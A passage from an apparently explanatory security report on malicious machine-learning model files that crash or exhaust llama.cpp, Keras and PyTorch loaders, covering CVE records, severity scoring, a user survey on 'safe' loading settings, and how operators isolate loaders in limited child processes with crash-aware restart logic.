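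MITRE assigned no CVE numbers despite months of requests. VulnCheck reserved ten on 7 May 2026. On 1 June, five of the ten flaws remained unpatched in build b9445. Tokarev and Itach published patches for those five. The CVE numbers helped alert people who distribute llama.cpp. On 12 August, for example, Red Hat opened a tracking entry that requires the maintainers of its community packages to check whether the unloading flaw affects them.

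### How other projects treat crashes

vLLM treats a crash as a vulnerability, but usually a less urgent one. It rates flaws that cause only denial of service with limited impact as moderate, and fixes them through public pull requests. For high and critical flaws it prepares the fix privately and alerts a selected group before publishing. This is clearer than llama.cpp's exclusion, because a crash still gets a severity rating and a defined route to a fix.

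PyTorch's `weights_only` mode is not meant to protect against denial of service. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that TensorFlow's developers describe the SavedModel format as insecure for untrusted models. A guarantee that a file cannot crash the program would add little protection if loading the file may run an attacker's code.

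Google's open-source security team and the Keras team have given different answers about whether Keras must protect users from malicious model files. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras ignored its `safe_mode` setting when loading older HDF5 models, so those models could run code. Google's team declined to fix this and said it no longer considered `safe_mode` a security boundary. The Keras team accepted the same report and fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3. The Keras team has also fixed Keras's memory-exhaustion flaws, so in practice it treats those as its responsibility too.

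Severity scores offer little help in deciding how seriously to take a crash:

| Record | Flaw | Score | Attack assumed | Harm assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat, CVE-2026-0897 | Keras file that exhausts memory | 7.6 | Network, with user action | High to availability, low to confidentiality and integrity |
| NVD, CVE-2026-0897 | The same | 7.5 | Network, no user action | High to availability only |
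| ZDI-CAN-30979 | Unpublished llama.cpp flaw | 5.5 | Local, with user action | High to availability only |
| CVE-2026-52131 | Failed assertion in the GGUF reader | 7.5 | Network, no user action | High to confidentiality only |

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-0897* rates the Keras flaw as Important for its OpenShift AI product. The description mentions only memory exhaustion and a crash, but the score also includes some harm to confidentiality and integrity. Without that harm, the CVSS 3.1 score would be 6.5. Red Hat rates the llama.cpp recursion flaw as medium, but in a tracker for community packages, which it handles only on a best-effort basis. The two ratings therefore do not show that Red Hat considers a Keras crash worse than a llama.cpp crash.

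The score of 5.5 in vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30979* (2026) rests on the most realistic assumptions for a file that somebody has to download and open. The score in OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) is almost certainly wrong, because a failed assertion stops the program and does not normally disclose data.

### How many parsing flaws people record

Public records probably undercount these flaws. Wang and colleagues counted six cases of memory corruption in model parsing. They also counted 23 vulnerabilities involving uncontrolled resource consumption, but these range from missing allocation limits to slow text searches, and perhaps only a few of them involve model files. However, 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities in their sample (66%) came from Huntr, so the sample depends heavily on which projects offered bounties and what the bounty hunters looked for.

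Developers also fix some flaws without requesting a CVE number. *Known CVEs*, a researcher's list of llama.cpp flaws, lists several security fixes to the RPC code by commit, including one from February 2025. Other records appear late. OSV published CVE-2026-52131 in September 2026, although the flaw affects builds only up to b5693 and llama.cpp had reached b9445 by June.

A project's security policy also affects its CVE count. If the project stops treating server crashes as vulnerabilities, it will publish fewer advisories about them, even if the server crashes as often as before. A low CVE count is therefore poor evidence that a loader is robust.

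### What users expect from a "safe" setting

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded machine-learning models. The participants rated their comfort with short loading programs on a scale from 1 to 10, without being told that the survey was about security:

| Setting | Comfort when off | Comfort when on | Worried about code execution when off | When on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
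| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 | 8 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 | 13 |

The larger change for Keras may be due to the word "safe". It may also be because participants read in the PyTorch question they would have to obtain the model's code separately, which is another risk. Of the 53 participants, 39 would be more comfortable downloading from a hub with security scanners. Yet Hugging Face labelled two of the researchers' malicious files "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported the format.

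The survey had a small sample and did not ask about crashes or memory exhaustion. It shows that a reassuring name can increase people's trust in a loader, but not whether they expect the setting to stop a file from exhausting the computer's memory, which neither setting guarantees.

### Loading in a separate process

An operator can limit the damage without waiting for a fix. Red Hat advises people who must open untrusted Keras files to do so in an isolated environment with limited resources. The simplest version loads the model in a child process and never parses it in the parent, so if the library aborts, only the child crashes.

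The parent process should first check the file's length and have a small, separate program inspect the header, if there is one (pickle files have none). For safetensors and GGUF, this program can compare the declared sizes with the file's length, while HDF5 files need a memory budget.

The inspector needs limits of its own, since it also reads untrusted data. It may also interpret the file differently from the real loader, so passing inspection is not a reason to remove the child's limits. On Linux, the main ones are:

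| Limit | How to set it | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in use | `memory.max` on a control group, a set of processes with shared limits | Buffers that the loader fills | Memory on a graphics card |
| Address space | `RLIMIT_AS` | Enormous requests, before the loader fills anything | Several processes can each use the full limit |
| Processor time | `RLIMIT_CPU` | Endless loops | A process that waits and does no work |
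| Elapsed time | A deadline in the parent | Hangs of every kind | Nothing, if the parent kills all the child's processes |
| Size of a written file | `RLIMIT_FSIZE` | One enormous unpacked file | Many smaller files, which need a disk quota |

The address-space limit can also block legitimate models, because it counts memory-mapped files and the large address ranges that graphics libraries reserve. A control group is usually better for a large model. The operator should also limit the group's swap space. Otherwise, the child may swap to disk when it reaches the memory limit and slow down the whole machine.

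When several loader processes run at once, their combined memory limits have to be less than the machine's memory. On a server with 64 GB, four loaders limited to 12 GB each can use at most 48 GB, which leaves 16 GB for everything else. If the limit were 20 GB each, the four could exhaust the server's memory without any of them exceeding its limit.

A container does not provide all of this automatically. Docker, for example, doesn't limit memory unless the operator sets a limit. Resource limits don't stop malicious code from reading files or contacting other machines, so the child process should run without administrator rights, passwords or network access, and with permission to read only the model file.

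Keeping the model in a child process and sending it requests is safer than testing the file in a child and then loading it in the main process. The test catches crashes that happen every time, but the main process may use different settings, and memory corruption may not cause a crash during the test. Alternatively, the child can convert the model to safetensors, so the parent needs to read only that simpler format. The parent must still check the converted file as carefully as any other, because a malicious model may have taken control of the child.

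### Restarting without an endless loop

Automatic restarts don't help a service that loads the same malformed file each time. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, waits longer after each crash, by default up to five minutes, but normally keeps trying. To break the loop, the parent needs a record that survives the crash:

1. It computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and looks it up in the record.
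2. If the file has already failed twice, it refuses to load it and alerts the operator.
3. Otherwise it writes "started" to disk next to the hash, and only then starts the child.
4. If the child loads the model, the parent changes the entry to "loaded".
5. If the child dies or misses its deadline, the parent counts a failure.

Writing the entry before loading preserves a record of the attempt if the whole machine crashes. After a reboot, an entry that still reads "started" counts as a failed attempt. The record should also include the library's version, so that the operator can retry the file once the library is fixed. If a new file fails to load, the service can keep using the last model that worked.

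The parent can choose its response based on how the child ended. In a Linux shell, exit code 134 normally indicates an abort, 139 an invalid memory access and 137 a forced kill. The first two are good reasons to quarantine the file. A forced kill is ambiguous, because the machine may have run short of memory for reasons unrelated to the file. The control group's counters show whether the child reached its own memory limit. If it did not, the parent can try again later without quarantining the file.

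An attacker can change one byte of a file to give it a new hash, so a service that accepts uploads should also limit failures per account. If a queue automatically resends a request after each crash, one bad request can crash every new child process, so the queue should set that request aside after a few attempts.

### What isolation does not protect

Everyone who shares the child process still loses service when it crashes. Suppose a model takes two minutes to load and a malformed request crashes it immediately. An attacker who sends one such request every two minutes, or 720 a day, can keep the model offline almost continuously. Running a separate process for each customer limits the outage to one customer, but each process needs its own copy of the model in memory or on a graphics card. The operator can also block the sender, but this works only until the attacker finds another account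 or address.

Isolation doesn't protect data that the child process itself holds. In the Ollama leak, a separate process that only converted files would have held little data to leak, but one that also handled conversations could still have leaked them.

Ordinary memory limits also don't cover a graphics card's own memory. Several processes may share the card's driver, and because part of the driver runs inside the operating system, a fault there can affect the whole machine. Rohlf found this when fuzzing with Apple's graphics interface froze the computer. According to llama.cpp's security policy, models running on the same card may also be able to leak data to one another. A virtual machine with its own card isolates the loader better than a container does, but it costs more.

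Running the loader in a separate process doesn't protect against a file that loads without an error but contains the wrong weights. If the inspector and the loader handle duplicate tensor names differently, the child process may run a model that nobody has tested, without crashing or using an abnormal amount of memory.
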